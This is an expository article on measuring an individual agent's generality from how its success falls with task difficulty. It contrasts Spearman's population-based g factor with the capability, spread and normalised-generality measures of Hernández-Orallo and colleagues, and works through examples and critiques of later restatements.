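# Measuring generality by how success falls off with task difficulty

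## Spearman's general factor and why it describes a population

General intelligence is psychologists' term for whatever makes the same people do well on very different mental tests. Its best-known measure, the g factor, goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman, and researchers compute it from the differences between people in a group. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, proposed a measure for a single agent, meaning anything that can take a test, such as a person, a rat, a program or a group. They order tasks by difficulty and plot how the agent's success falls as the tasks get harder. The agent's capability is how far up the difficulty scale it succeeds, and its generality is how sharply its success then drops.

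### From a table of scores to one factor

Spearman's g is calculated from a response matrix, a table with one row per agent and one column per task. The invented example below shows five people's marks out of ten on three tests.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bob | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Cal | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Dee | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Eve | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Each column averages 5. To correlate vocabulary with arithmetic, we take each person's distance from the average on both tests (Ann is 3 below on one and 2 below on the other), multiply the two distances, and add up the products over all five people, which gives 18. We then divide by √(20 × 26), where 20 and 26 are the sums of the squared distances in the two columns. The result is a correlation of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to +1. Vocabulary and mazes correlate at 0.57, and arithmetic and mazes at 0.62. All three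 correlations are positive, which means that people who beat the average on one test tend to beat it on the others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. The calculation uses a person's marks only as distances from the group's average.

Spearman's first evidence was not much bigger than this. He reported it in Spearman (1904), *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. At an English preparatory school, Spearman played 48 pairs of tones to 33 boys, who wrote down which tone of each pair was higher. He set the results beside their examination ranks in four subjects, adjusted for age, and a ranking of their musical talent. Eleven boys took no music lessons, and practice sharpens the ear for pitch, so he left them out. The other 22 produced these correlations:

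| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every correlation in the table is positive, even the one between music and mathematics. The correlations also almost always shrink as one reads down or to the right, an ordering Spearman called a hierarchy. He concluded that every kind of intellectual work draws on "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and that anything else an activity requires is specific to that activity. He estimated the ratio of the common part to the specific part at 15 to 1 in classics and 1 to 4 in music.

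Some of Spearman's evidence for a general factor rested on heavy corrections for measurement error. Among 24 village children, ratings of intelligence correlated with tests of hearing, sight and touch at an average of only 0.38. After correction, he estimated a correlation of 1.00 between what the ratings had in common and what the sense tests had in common.

Why should a hierarchy point to one factor? The reasoning is easier to follow in Spearman (1927), in *The Abilities of Man*, which has an imaginary table for five tests: naming opposites, completion, memory, discrimination and cancellation. Suppose each test has a single number, its loading, which is its correlation with a common factor, and suppose nothing else connects the tests. Then the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 reproduce Spearman's table exactly: completion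 and memory, for instance, correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Now take any four tests a, b, p and q. It follows that

r(a,p) × r(b,q) − r(a,q) × r(b,p) = 0,

because both products multiply the same four loadings. Spearman called this the tetrad equation. With opposites, discrimination, completion and cancellation it reads 0.80 × 0.09 − 0.30 × 0.24 = 0.

Spearman used the equation in the other direction. If it holds throughout a table of correlations, he showed, then every score in the underlying data splits into two independent parts:

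score of person x on test a = r(a,g) × g(x) + r(a,s) × s(a,x).

g(x) is one number per person, the same for every test, and s(a,x) is that person's specific factor for test a alone. The two multipliers are the weights of the general and specific parts in that test. Real tables fit only roughly. For classics, French, pitch and music in the schoolboy data, the three possible tetrad differences are about 0.03, 0.04 and 0.08 in size, and a sample of 22 could easily produce such differences by chance. Chance does not explain other misfits, such as the one between two tests that involve crossing out every letter a or every letter e on a page. These tests share far more than g, and Spearman had to allow for "group factors" that some tests share and others don't.

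Psychologists since then have kept g but put it at the top of a hierarchy, with domains such as memory and verbal ability below it and individual tests at the bottom. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021), a review of the field, reports that g usually accounts for about 40% of the variance in test scores, sometimes more. That figure comes largely from John Carroll's reanalysis of more than 400 twentieth-century studies, all of which showed the positive manifold.

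That percentage is the average of the squared loadings. In Spearman's imaginary table it would be (1 + 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09) / 5, or 44%. It depends on the method as well as the data. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range of 40–60%. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, a study of volunteers in a large British health project, a general factor accounted for 40% of the variance in four tests, but the first principal component accounted for 55%. A principal component is a weighted sum of the test scores, so it includes some of what is peculiar to each test along with what the tests share. *How well is psychometric g indexed by global composites* (Reynolds, Floyd and Niileksela, 2013) gives a much larger figure, 82–83%, but this is the share of g in a test battery's overall score, and adding up many tests lets their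 specific parts cancel.

These percentages don't show what g is. Spearman wrote that it was "primarily not any concrete thing but only a value or magnitude". His critic Godfrey Thomson argued that a great many small influences, such as genes, habits and scraps of knowledge, would produce the same correlations as a few common factors (quoted in Tredoux, 2025, *A Gaggle of Gs*). Deary and colleagues still describe the cause as unknown.

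### The factor and the score

The g factor, one of two easily confused quantities called g, belongs to the whole table of people and tests. Hernández-Orallo (2019) points out in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* that the positive manifold is a property neither of the tests alone nor of the population alone. The correlations change with the people tested. When researchers at Columbia University found an average correlation of only 0.06 between students' test results and their course marks, Spearman explained it partly by arguing that university students are a selected group, more alike in intellect than schoolchildren, and so bound to show weaker correlations. The choice of tests also matters, at least when a battery has few of them. Floyd (2013) warns that the general factor from one battery may differ from another's. According to Deary and colleagues, the differences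 are small with large samples and diverse tests, and two batteries rank people in much the same order.

A g score, the g(x) in Spearman's equation, estimates one person's standing on the factor relative to the other people tested. If Dee is scored with four stronger people, her g score drops even though her answers haven't changed. If she is the only person tested, she can't be given a g score at all. Each column then holds one number, whose distance from the average is zero, so the correlation formula becomes zero divided by zero.

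A g score can still be very useful. Intelligence test scores at age 11 correlate with national examination results at 16 by as much as 0.8 in some studies. But a g score does not describe how a person's successes are distributed. Someone who is middling at every test can have the same g score as someone who is brilliant at half of them and hopeless at the rest. The specific factors capture this unevenness, but they too are relative to the group, because they measure departures from what the group's pattern would predict. A large g factor means that the people in the sample differ mostly along one dimension, and they could still all be bad at the same things.

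Hernández-Orallo shows that the variance of one agent's results along a row does not work as a measure of its generality. An agent with marks of 3, 3, 2 and 3 has a quarter of the variance of an agent with 6, 6, 4 and 6, although the second set is the first one doubled. If items are pass-or-fail and an agent passes a proportion p of them, the variance is p(1 − p) whichever items it passes, so the variance adds no information beyond the average.

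An agent whose scores vary less across tasks can still be the less general one, as an example from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues shows. Two agents each take 24 pass-or-fail items, in six tasks of four items, and each gets 15 right. Their variance across items is the same, 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23. Across tasks, the first agent's variance is 0.016 and the second's is 0.203, which makes the first look more general. It gets something right in every task, while the second fails two tasks completely. But the first agent also gets every item in one of four subject areas wrong, including the easy ones, and the division into tasks hides this. When the items are sorted by difficulty, the second agent is reliable on the easy ones and its success then falls sharply, while the first is about equally patchy at every level. If being general means handling everything up to some level of difficulty,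 the second agent is more general, despite its higher variance across tasks.

### The items that tests leave out

Ordinary test construction narrows the range of difficulty. An item that half of a group passes has a variance across people of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If 95% pass, the variance is under 0.05. If everybody passes or everybody fails, the variance is zero, so the item does not distinguish between people and its correlation with other items is undefined. Test makers therefore drop such items. Researchers on animal cognition also keep their tasks within a middling range of difficulty to avoid floor and ceiling effects. Hernández-Orallo had to add a tiny random number to every result to compute correlations for a video-game contest between programs, because no program had won anything on some of the tasks.

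Selecting which tests to give is as old as intelligence testing. Examiners using Alfred Binet's scale gave a child only the small part near the child's own level. They assumed, as Spearman describes, that the child would pass everything easier and fail everything harder. He also complained that test makers tried out many tests and kept those that correlated best with the rest. He compared this to a merchant who offers a "sample" of mixed wheat after removing the inferior grains. A battery filtered this way will have a higher average correlation among its tests than the pool it came from.

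This is an efficient way to rank people, but a poor way to judge whether somebody is general. If a child reasons well but cannot do some simple thing that almost all other children can do, the examiner will miss it, because Binet's method skips the easier tests and assumes the child would pass them. The examiner will also miss an isolated success far above a person's usual level, because the hardest tests are skipped too. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also connect this narrow range of difficulty with the dispute over Spearman's law of diminishing returns, the claim that g accounts for less of the variation among abler people.

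### Turning the curve round

Psychologists do have a standard way of putting people and items on one scale. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate agents' abilities and items' difficulties together from a response matrix. A common version gives the probability that a person passes an item as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the person's ability, b the item's difficulty and a its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. With a = 1, a person one unit above the item's difficulty passes 73% of the time, and a person one unit below it 27%. With a = 3 those figures become 95% and 5%, so the item sorts people much more sharply. Fix an item and let θ vary, and the formula traces an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 as people get abler.

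The model's estimates depend on the group tested. A person's ability is estimated relative to that population, and an item that everyone passes has no finite best estimate of its difficulty b, because a lower value always fits the data slightly better. The model also treats discrimination a, which sets the steepness of the curve, as a property of the item. If all items have the same a, every person has the same curve as difficulty varies, shifted left or right according to ability, so one person cannot be more general than another.

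An agent characteristic curve plots a single agent's average success, ψ(h), on tasks at each difficulty level h. The curve normally falls as difficulty increases, and its steepness is a property of the agent. A perfectly general agent would succeed on every task up to some difficulty and fail on every harder one, so its curve would be a step. The curve would be flat if the agent's successes had nothing to do with difficulty. The points don't have to fit a formula. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that real curves are rarely smooth S-shapes, and they base their measures on areas under the curves instead of slopes.

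Very easy and very hard tasks are useless for telling people apart, but on a curve of success against difficulty they show whether an agent reliably succeeds at the easiest tasks and fails at the hardest. Drawing the curve requires only the agent's row of the response matrix and a difficulty for each task. If those difficulties come from the tasks themselves, such as the size of a maze or the number of smells a rat must remember, no other agent's results are needed. If they come from how often other agents fail, the curve again depends on a population. This matters most for programs, which have no natural population. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues intend their measure to answer whether one agent's generality can be stated without reference to any other agent.

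## Capability, spread and generality: the definitions worked through

Variance across tasks put the two agents with 15 of 24 items right in the wrong order. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues attribute this to three assumptions behind using variance this way: that a score of 0.75 is worth the same on every task, that the division into tasks matches real divisions of subject matter, and that the tasks are about equally hard.

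The last assumption is the most harmful, as a smaller example shows. *I.G.* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), an early report on the measure, compares an agent that scores 0.85, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75 on five tasks with one that scores 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Both average 0.8, and their variances are 0.002 and 0.16. If the third task is the hardest of the five, the second agent performs perfectly up to some level of difficulty and fails only beyond it. If the third task is the easiest, the same agent fails the easiest task and completes all the harder ones. Its variance is 0.16 in both cases because the calculation doesn't use the tasks' order of difficulty.

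### From the curve to capability

In the new measure, difficulty h is a number from zero upwards. The agent characteristic curve plots success ψ(h) at each difficulty, as a proportion of the best possible result. Splitting an average by difficulty is an older idea. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) called the resulting plot an "agent response curve" and pointed out that two agents' curves can cross, with one agent ahead at difficulty 3 and behind at difficulty 7.

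Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, taken from h = 0 upwards.

Since ψ is a proportion, the area is in units of difficulty. If difficulty is the number of smells a rat must remember, capability is also a number of smells. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond has Ψ = 5. For a smooth curve that is symmetric about its midpoint, Ψ is the difficulty at which success falls to one half, also known as ability in item response theory. When the data are separate points, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues join them with straight lines and measure the area underneath.

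Capability counts each unit of difficulty equally, however many items the test has there, so it is a different measure from the average score. If the agent with the limit at 5 takes a test with 90 items below that limit and 10 above it, its average score is 90%. With 10 items below and 90 above, its average score is 10%, but its capability is 5 on both tests. Capability does depend on how the units of difficulty are spaced, so a logarithmic scale would give a different value.

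The area also has to be finite, but guessing can make it infinite. Suppose our agent guesses on every question beyond difficulty 5 and gets a quarter of them right. Its capability is then 6.25 if the scale stops at 10, 8.75 if it stops at 20, and infinite if it never stops. Hernández-Orallo's 2018 report suggests either fixing a maximum difficulty or counting a task as accomplished only if the agent's expected success on it reaches some threshold, such as 70%, so that lucky guesses count for nothing.

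### From capability to spread

Two agents can have the same area under their curves with their successes in quite different places. To register where the successes lie, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues weight each one by its difficulty:

M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh.

Dividing M by Ψ gives ℍ, the average difficulty of the agent's successes. If an agent succeeds at everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder, its successes are evenly spaced between 0 and 5, so ℍ is 2.5, half the capability Ψ. The same ratio holds wherever the cutoff falls, so 2ℍ − Ψ is zero for a perfectly general agent. It grows as successes on harder tasks replace successes on easier ones.

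Two adjustments turn this into spread. Multiplying by Ψ makes the result independent of how far up the scale the agent's curve lies, and the square root brings it back to units of difficulty:

S = √((2ℍ − Ψ) × Ψ) = √(2M − Ψ²).

Generality is the reciprocal, Γ = 1/S.

Four invented agents show how the numbers behave. Each takes tasks of difficulty 0 to 10, and each has a capability of 5.

| Agent's success | M | ℍ | S | Γ |
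|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step: always up to 5, never beyond | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0 | infinite |
| Linear decline: from 1 at difficulty 0 to 0 at difficulty 10 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 2.89 | 0.35 |
| Constant: half the time at every difficulty | 25 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Inverted step: never up to 5, always beyond | 37.5 | 7.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

For the linear decline, ψ(h) = 1 − h/10, so M is the integral of h − h²/10 from 0 to 10, which is 50 − 33.3 = 16.7. Doubling that and subtracting 25 leaves 8.33, whose square root is 2.89.

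*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) describes two calculators that correspond to the step and the constant curve. An ordinary pocket calculator multiplies any numbers that fit its display and fails on longer ones. People still think of it as general, but they wouldn't say the same of a calculator that could multiply only even numbers. If odd and even numbers are equally common, a quarter of multiplications at any length involve two even numbers, so the second calculator's curve is flat at 0.25.

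Correlation between success and difficulty is a poor measure of generality because it ranks a linear decline above a sharp drop. An agent whose success declines linearly with difficulty has a correlation of −1. An agent whose success drops in a single step at the middle of the scale is more general in this sense, but Hernández-Orallo gives its correlation as −0.866.

### What the definitions imply

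Hernández-Orallo and colleagues list eight properties of these measures. One is that capability and spread have the same units as difficulty. Γ therefore has reciprocal units, such as "per smell", and can't be compared between tests with different difficulty scales.

Another property, translation, concerns agents that improve without changing the shape of their curve. Move a curve k units towards harder tasks and let the agent succeed at everything in the gap this opens. Capability rises by k. The gap adds k²/2 to M, and every old success is now k units harder, which adds kΨ. So the new squared spread is

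2(M + kΨ + k²/2) − (Ψ + k)² = 2M − Ψ²,

exactly what it was. In Hernández-Orallo's 2018 report, two plotted agents differ by a shift of about 4 units. Their capabilities are 10.50 and 14.51, and both have a spread of 0.25. Without the multiplication by Ψ the measure would fail this test. Shift the linear decline up by 10 units and 2ℍ − Ψ drops from 1.67 to 0.56, although the agent's success still takes 10 units to fall from 1 to 0.

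The proof depends on the agent being perfect in the gap. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore recommend tests whose tasks range from so easy that every agent passes them all to so hard that every agent fails.

Compactness is the property that an agent becomes more general when it trades success on harder tasks for an equal amount of success on easier ones. The trade lowers M but leaves the area Ψ unchanged, so 2M − Ψ² falls. Since ψ cannot exceed 1, an agent can keep making such trades until it succeeds at everything below difficulty Ψ. The curve is then a step, with M equal to Ψ²/2 and spread equal to zero. Only a step therefore has maximum generality. The same reasoning shows that 2M − Ψ² is never negative, so spread is always defined.

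On a scale that ends at difficulty q, a curve with constant success c has Ψ = cq and M = cq²/2, so its squared spread is cq² − c²q², or Ψ(q − Ψ). The inverted step, which has all its successes at the top of the scale, has the largest possible M for a given Ψ, and its squared spread is 2Ψ(q − Ψ). With Ψ = 5 and q = 10, these are 25 and 50, the squares of the last two spreads in the table.

The last two properties are about predicting which tasks an agent will solve. A perfectly general agent that solves one task also solves every easier task. If two agents are both perfectly general, the more capable one solves everything the other solves. Neither property is guaranteed when generality is finite. The second can fail even if one agent's curve lies above the other's at every difficulty. For example, if one agent solves six of ten tasks at some difficulty and another solves four, those four may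 be exactly the ones the first agent fails.

### Spread as a standard deviation

When a curve only falls, spread has a familiar meaning. Suppose the agent solves every task of a given kind up to a difficulty limit D and none past it, and suppose every kind is equally common at every difficulty. D varies between kinds, and ψ(h) is the share of kinds for which D is greater than h.

The average of D is then the area under the curve, because each unit of difficulty counts towards D only for the kinds whose limit lies beyond it. D² can be built up in the same way, as the integral of 2h from 0 to D. Averaging over all kinds gives the integral of 2hψ(h), which is 2M. A variance is the average square minus the squared average, so

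variance of D = 2M − Ψ² = S².

Capability is the average of the agent's limits, and spread is their standard deviation. For the linear decline, the limit D is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, so its standard deviation is 10/√12, or about 2.89. For the constant curve, D is 0 for half the kinds of task and 10 for the other half, so its standard deviation is 5. The inverted step can't be interpreted this way, because the share of limits above difficulty h can't rise as h rises.

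Hernández-Orallo proved this in 2018 for normally distributed limits, assuming almost none of the distribution falls below zero difficulty. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, M is (μ² + σ²)/2 and S is σ. The steepest slope of the curve is then 1/(σ√(2π)), so an agent with σ = 2 loses at most about 20 percentage points of success per unit of difficulty. The argument needs only a curve that falls from 1 to 0, so it also applies to the S-shaped curve of item response theory, where the spread is about 1.81/a for discrimination a.

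In the 2018 report, three agents with capabilities of about 10.5 have different spreads, even though their pass-or-fail results all have the same variance, 0.24. The spread is 1.82 for a logistic curve, 1.99 for a normal one, and 0.25 for a much steeper normal one. Two agents that the report presents as "maximally general" have a generality of 17.32 instead of infinity. Joining the plotted points with straight lines would explain this result. If neighbouring difficulties are 0.2 apart, a perfect step becomes a slope 0.2 wide. Its standard deviation is 0.2/√12, and the reciprocal is 17.32. In practice, then, the largest generality an agent can get depends on how closely the test's difficulties are spaced.

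This reading also shows a limit of the measure, since agents with very different weaknesses can have the same Γ. Suppose an agent always fails at one of four subjects, even at the easiest level, and always succeeds at the other three up to difficulty 6.67. Its limits are 0, 6.67, 6.67 and 6.67, which average 5 with a standard deviation of 2.89. The agent whose success declines in a straight line has the same capability and spread, so Γ is 0.35 for both. But that agent may have limits scattered evenly across dozens of subjects, or its performance may simply vary from one attempt to the next, which psychologists would call low person reliability. To find the subject the first agent can't do, one has to look at which items it failed.

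### A scale from −1 to +1

To compare agents across tests with different units, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues normalise generality. For a given capability Ψ on a scale from 0 to q, the squared spread runs from 0 for a step to 2Ψ(q − Ψ) for an inverted step. The constant curve has a squared spread of Ψ(q − Ψ), halfway between the two. They want a number γ that is +1 for the step, 0 for the constant curve and −1 for the inverted step.

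Their printed formula does not deliver this. It defines a normalised spread

s = √((S² − S²const) / (S²max − S²const))

and sets γ = −s. For the inverted step the fraction is 1 and γ is −1, and for the constant curve both are 0. But any agent with less spread than the constant curve makes the fraction negative, and a negative number has no real square root. For a perfect step the formula asks for √(−1). It works only for agents that are no better than flat.

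There are two simple repairs. One is to take the square root of the fraction's size and then attach the sign, so that γ is positive whenever S is below the constant value. The other is to drop the root altogether, which leaves

γ = 1 − S² / (Ψ(q − Ψ)).

With or without the signed root, the formula gives the three intended values and ranks agents in the same order, but the values in between differ. The linear decline has γ = 0.82 with the signed root and 0.67 without it. The signed root stays closer to the printed formula, and one of the results also supports it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues report an average γ of 0.28 for ten rats and describe most of them as very close to a constant curve. With the signed root, a γ of 0.28 means a spread only 4% below that of a constant curve, compared with 15% below without it. The choice affects how to interpret modest values of γ, which can come from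 almost flat curves.

Under either repair, a negative γ shows that the agent's measured success rises with difficulty somewhere. If success only falls with difficulty, the agent's limits D all lie between 0 and q, so D² is never more than qD. The average of D² is then at most qΨ, and the variance is at most qΨ − Ψ², the constant curve's squared spread, so γ can't be negative. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call agents with negative γ "abstruse" and describe them as failing more on the easy items. With few items per level, measured success can rise with difficulty by chance.

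Normalising also helps near the ends of the scale, where there is little room for spread. On a scale of 0 to 10, an agent with a capability of 9 and a spread of 2.89 is almost as scattered as a constant curve, whose spread at that capability is 3, so its γ with the signed root is only 0.27. At a capability of 5, a linear decline has the same spread but is much more orderly.

The drawback is that γ depends on where the scale ends. If we add tasks of difficulty 10 to 20 to the linear decline example and the agent fails them all, its capability and spread stay the same, but γ rises from 0.82 to 0.94 with the signed root, or from 0.67 to 0.89 without it. So a tester can raise an agent's γ by adding impossible tasks. If the agent can guess, adding harder tasks may lower γ instead. For the agent with the limit at 5 and a 25% chance of success on everything harder, extending the scale from 10 to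 20 raises the spread from 2.17 to 6.50 and lowers γ.

### A counterpart to discrimination

In the same year as Hernández-Orallo's report, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo tried a different formula. They sorted tasks into bins of similar difficulty, calculated the variance of the agent's results within each bin, added up those variances and took the reciprocal:

generality = 1 / Σ σ²(h).

In item response theory, an item has a difficulty and a discrimination, but an agent has only an ability, the counterpart of difficulty. Generality is meant to restore the symmetry by giving the agent a counterpart of discrimination, defined as how steeply the agent's success falls as items get harder.

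For the S-shaped logistic curve, adding up the variances gives an exact measure of steepness. When results are pass or fail, their variance at difficulty h is ψ(1 − ψ). A logistic curve with steepness a falls at a rate of aψ(1 − ψ), so the variance at each difficulty is the rate of fall divided by a. The curve falls by 1 in total over the whole scale, so the variances, added up over narrow bins, come to 1/a. The reciprocal of that sum is a, which makes an agent's generality the same kind of number as an item's discrimination.

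When all items have the same discrimination, item response theory gives every agent an equally steep curve. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo therefore found differences in generality only when they plotted success directly from the results of game-playing programs. To compare the programs, they used the slope of each program's curve at a score of 0.5 as a stand-in for the formula.

The result of their formula also depends on the number of bins. With a single bin, it is the reciprocal of the overall variance, a measure they call "regularity", which ignores difficulty. If there are too many bins, each holds too few results for its variance to be reliable. They used at least four bins with at least ten tasks in each.

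The four agents from the table reveal a more serious problem. With an integral in place of the sum, the step has no variance at any difficulty level, so its generality is infinite, as it should be. The linear decline gets 0.6 and the constant curve 0.4. But the inverted step, which fails every easy task and passes every hard one, also has no variance at any level, so its generality is infinite too. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe the maximum as belonging to an agent that passes every task up to some difficulty and fails every task beyond it, but under their formula other agents can reach it. If tasks allow partial scores, an agent that scores exactly half marks on every task also has zero variance in every bin and counts as perfectly general.

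Spread avoids both results because M depends on where the successes fall on the scale. The inverted step gets the worst possible value, and constant half marks get S = 5 on a scale of 0 to 10, the same as passing half the tasks at each level.

### A restatement that changes the ranking

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should stop asking whether language models are intelligent and measure their generality instead. They adopt the agent characteristic curve and credit Hernández-Orallo and colleagues with the relation between spread and generality. Their formula for spread, however, is a different one:

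S² = ∫ (h − ℍ)² ψ(h) dh,

where ℍ is again the average difficulty of the agent's successes. This looks like the ordinary definition of a variance, and it measures how far the successes lie from one another along the scale. The original measures how far the curve is from a step.

For a perfect step, the successes fill the range from 0 to Ψ, and the formula gives S² = Ψ³/12. A step at 5 has S = 3.23 and a generality of 0.31. A step at 10 has S = 9.13 and a generality of 0.11. Both agents solve everything up to their limit and nothing beyond it, so the original measure gives both infinite generality. Under the restated formula, the more capable agent counts as less general because it succeeds over a wider range. The units also change, with S² now in cubed units of difficulty.

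The inverted step also has S = 3.23, because its successes fill a range of the same width, so the formula gives the same spread to an agent that solves only the easy half of the tasks and one that solves only the hard half. An agent that fails everything up to difficulty 9 and solves everything from 9 to 10 has a restated spread of 0.29 and a generality of about 3.5, more than ten times that of the step at 5. Its γ under the original measure is −1. Dividing the integral by Ψ would make it a proper variance but would not solve the problem, because a step would then get Ψ²/12, which still grows with capability.

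Dhar and colleagues write that a small spread means success "concentrated on the easier portion of the domain before a clean decline". This is true of the original formula but not of theirs. Elsewhere in the paper, they define generality as a model's average performance over all tasks, which would make the four agents in the table equally general.

Their argument for looking at the curve still holds, and it counts against that second definition. They point out that two systems with the same average can perform very differently when the mix of difficulties changes. The four agents each average 50% on tasks spread evenly from 0 to 10. On a test limited to difficulties 0 to 5, the step would score 100%, the linear decline 75%, the constant curve 50% and the inverted step 0%.

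Predicting scores on a new mix of difficulties requires the whole curve, so Dhar and colleagues go too far when they treat Γ as the one thing an evaluation must recover to be predictive. Even with the original formula, the agent with no ability in one of four subjects has the same capability and generality as the agent whose success declines linearly, but on tasks of difficulty 0 to 2 the first would score 75% and the second 90%.

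## How individual generality relates to Spearman's g

General individuals produce positive correlations, but a strong g factor does not imply that a population consists of general individuals, because it can also appear when nobody is general.

### When every agent is perfectly general

Suppose every agent passes all items up to its own difficulty limit and fails all harder ones. Take one item that 80% of agents pass and another that 20% pass. Anyone who passes the harder item also passes the easier one, so 20% pass both. If the items were unrelated, only 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% would pass both. The difference, 0.04, is the covariance. Each item has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, so the correlation is 0.04 / (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.25.

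If a share p passes the easier item and a share u passes the harder one, the correlation is √(u(1 − p) / (p(1 − u))). This is always positive, but it reaches 1 only when the two pass rates are equal. Hernández-Orallo gives an average of about 0.47 when difficulties and capabilities follow the same normal distribution. The exact value is π²/4 − 2, or about 0.467, and it holds for any distribution they share, because pass rates are then spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the correlations depend only on pass rates.

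Hernández-Orallo reports average correlations above 0.99 between tests when items are assigned to them at random. Each test then has about the same mix of difficulties, so an agent that passes 60% of the items in one test passes about 60% in every other. A test made only of items that 80% of agents pass and a test made only of items that 20% pass would correlate at just 0.25. The fifteen correlations in Spearman's schoolboy table average 0.61, though measurement error and unequal difficulty could explain part of the gap between that and 0.99.

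Perfect generality doesn't guarantee a single common factor either, at least for single items. Take four items with pass rates of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. Spearman's tetrad equation requires that, however we split the items into two pairs, the product of the two pairs' correlations is the same. Pairing the two easiest and the two hardest gives 0.61 × 0.61 = 0.375, but both other pairings give 0.167. One common factor can't reproduce these correlations, even though each agent's limit alone determines all its responses. The psychologist Louis Guttman's definition fits this case better. As Hernández-Orallo quotes it, a population shows generality if it has "all correlations positive or zero", with no need for a common factor.

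### When nobody is

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also claim the converse, that a perfect manifold would imply perfect generality in every agent. This is true for single pass-or-fail items, but only in the extreme case where every agent passes all the items or none of them, because two items correlate at 1 only if exactly the same agents pass both.

The claim is false for tests made of many items. One counterexample is a population in which a third of the agents succeed at random on 30% of items, a third on 50% and a third on 70%, whatever the difficulty. All the curves are flat, so normalised generality γ is 0 throughout. Single items correlate at only 0.11, but tests of 100 items correlate at 0.92 and tests of 1,000 items at 0.99, because luck averages out and leaves the differences in overall success rate. Hernández-Orallo had made this point himself in the 2018 report. He wrote "This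 is not generality" about the perfect g that results from copying a perfect agent and adding a different amount of noise to each copy.

The trouble is that correlations don't depend on which items are hard. Consider a population of agents that fail everything below some difficulty and pass everything above it, each with its own cutoff. Its response matrix looks just like that of a perfectly general population with the columns in reverse order. Every correlation is the same, yet γ is −1 for every agent instead of +1. (This can happen only if the difficulties come from the items themselves. If difficulty means how many agents fail, the order reverses too.)

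Low generality can even produce negative correlations. If half of a population solves every word problem and no number problem, and the other half does the opposite, a word test and a number test correlate at −1. Everybody's curve is flat at 0.5 if both kinds of problem are equally common at each difficulty. If each test instead contains equal numbers of both kinds, everybody scores 50% on both tests, which leaves no variance to correlate. In a population of perfectly general agents, all item correlations are positive, so tests built from those items also correlate positively, however the items are grouped.

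Hernández-Orallo calls negative manifolds very rare in research on human intelligence. Their rarity is evidence against a population split into word specialists and number specialists, but it is consistent with everyone being moderately general, or with a mix of general people and people with uneven abilities. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that a strong g can also coexist with a few extreme specialists.

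### Differences in capability and the spread of a group

A population can also enter the new measure directly, when researchers average the results of a group and treat it as one agent. Capability Ψ and the weighted area M both average in the simple way: the group's value is the mean of its members' values. Spread does not, because its formula contains Ψ². For each member, 2M = S² + Ψ², so

squared spread of the average curve = mean of (S² + Ψ²) − (mean of Ψ)² = mean of S² + variance of Ψ.

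Two perfectly general agents with limits at difficulties 3 and 7 have an average curve of 1 up to difficulty 3, 0.5 from there to 7, and 0 beyond. The capability of this curve is 5, and its squared spread is 4, which is the variance of 3 and 7. The group therefore has a generality of 0.5, although each member's is infinite. Similarly, a smooth S-shaped curve for a large group may be the average of individual curves that are all steps.

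This matters for two comparisons in the 2021 paper. On a trial-and-error learning test, a pooled group of humans was less general than a pooled group of learning programs with similar capability. Part or all of that gap may come from differences in capability between the humans. On an object recognition task, the researchers pooled 1,472 people into one "agent", which had the highest generality of the eight agents compared. Pooling can't explain that lead, because it can only add to the humans' spread.

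The same two terms also determine how strongly tests correlate, under some simplifying assumptions. Let each test cover one subject at all difficulties, and let an agent's score be its limit in that subject. The score is then the agent's capability plus a departure peculiar to the subject. If the departures average zero on each test, are equally large on all tests and are unrelated from one test to another, the covariance between two tests is the variance of Ψ. The variance of each test is that plus the mean squared spread. So

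correlation between tests = variance of Ψ / (variance of Ψ + mean of S²).

If every agent has a spread of 2.89 and their capabilities have a standard deviation of 5, tests correlate at 0.75. With the same spread but a standard deviation of only 1, the correlation falls to 0.11. Agents with a spread of 0.5 are far more general, but if their capabilities have a standard deviation of only 0.25, their tests correlate at 0.20. A strong g factor therefore indicates that people differ from one another a lot compared with how uneven each of them is, but not that their unevenness is small.

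Hernández-Orallo suggests that when a group works together, rather than being averaged, perfectly general members are a poor choice, because the most capable one can already do everything the others can. A word specialist and a number specialist would together solve every problem, provided they knew who should answer. He proposes using this view of individual generality to re-examine the "c factor", a counterpart of g that researchers have reported for groups.

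### Older measures of a consistent person

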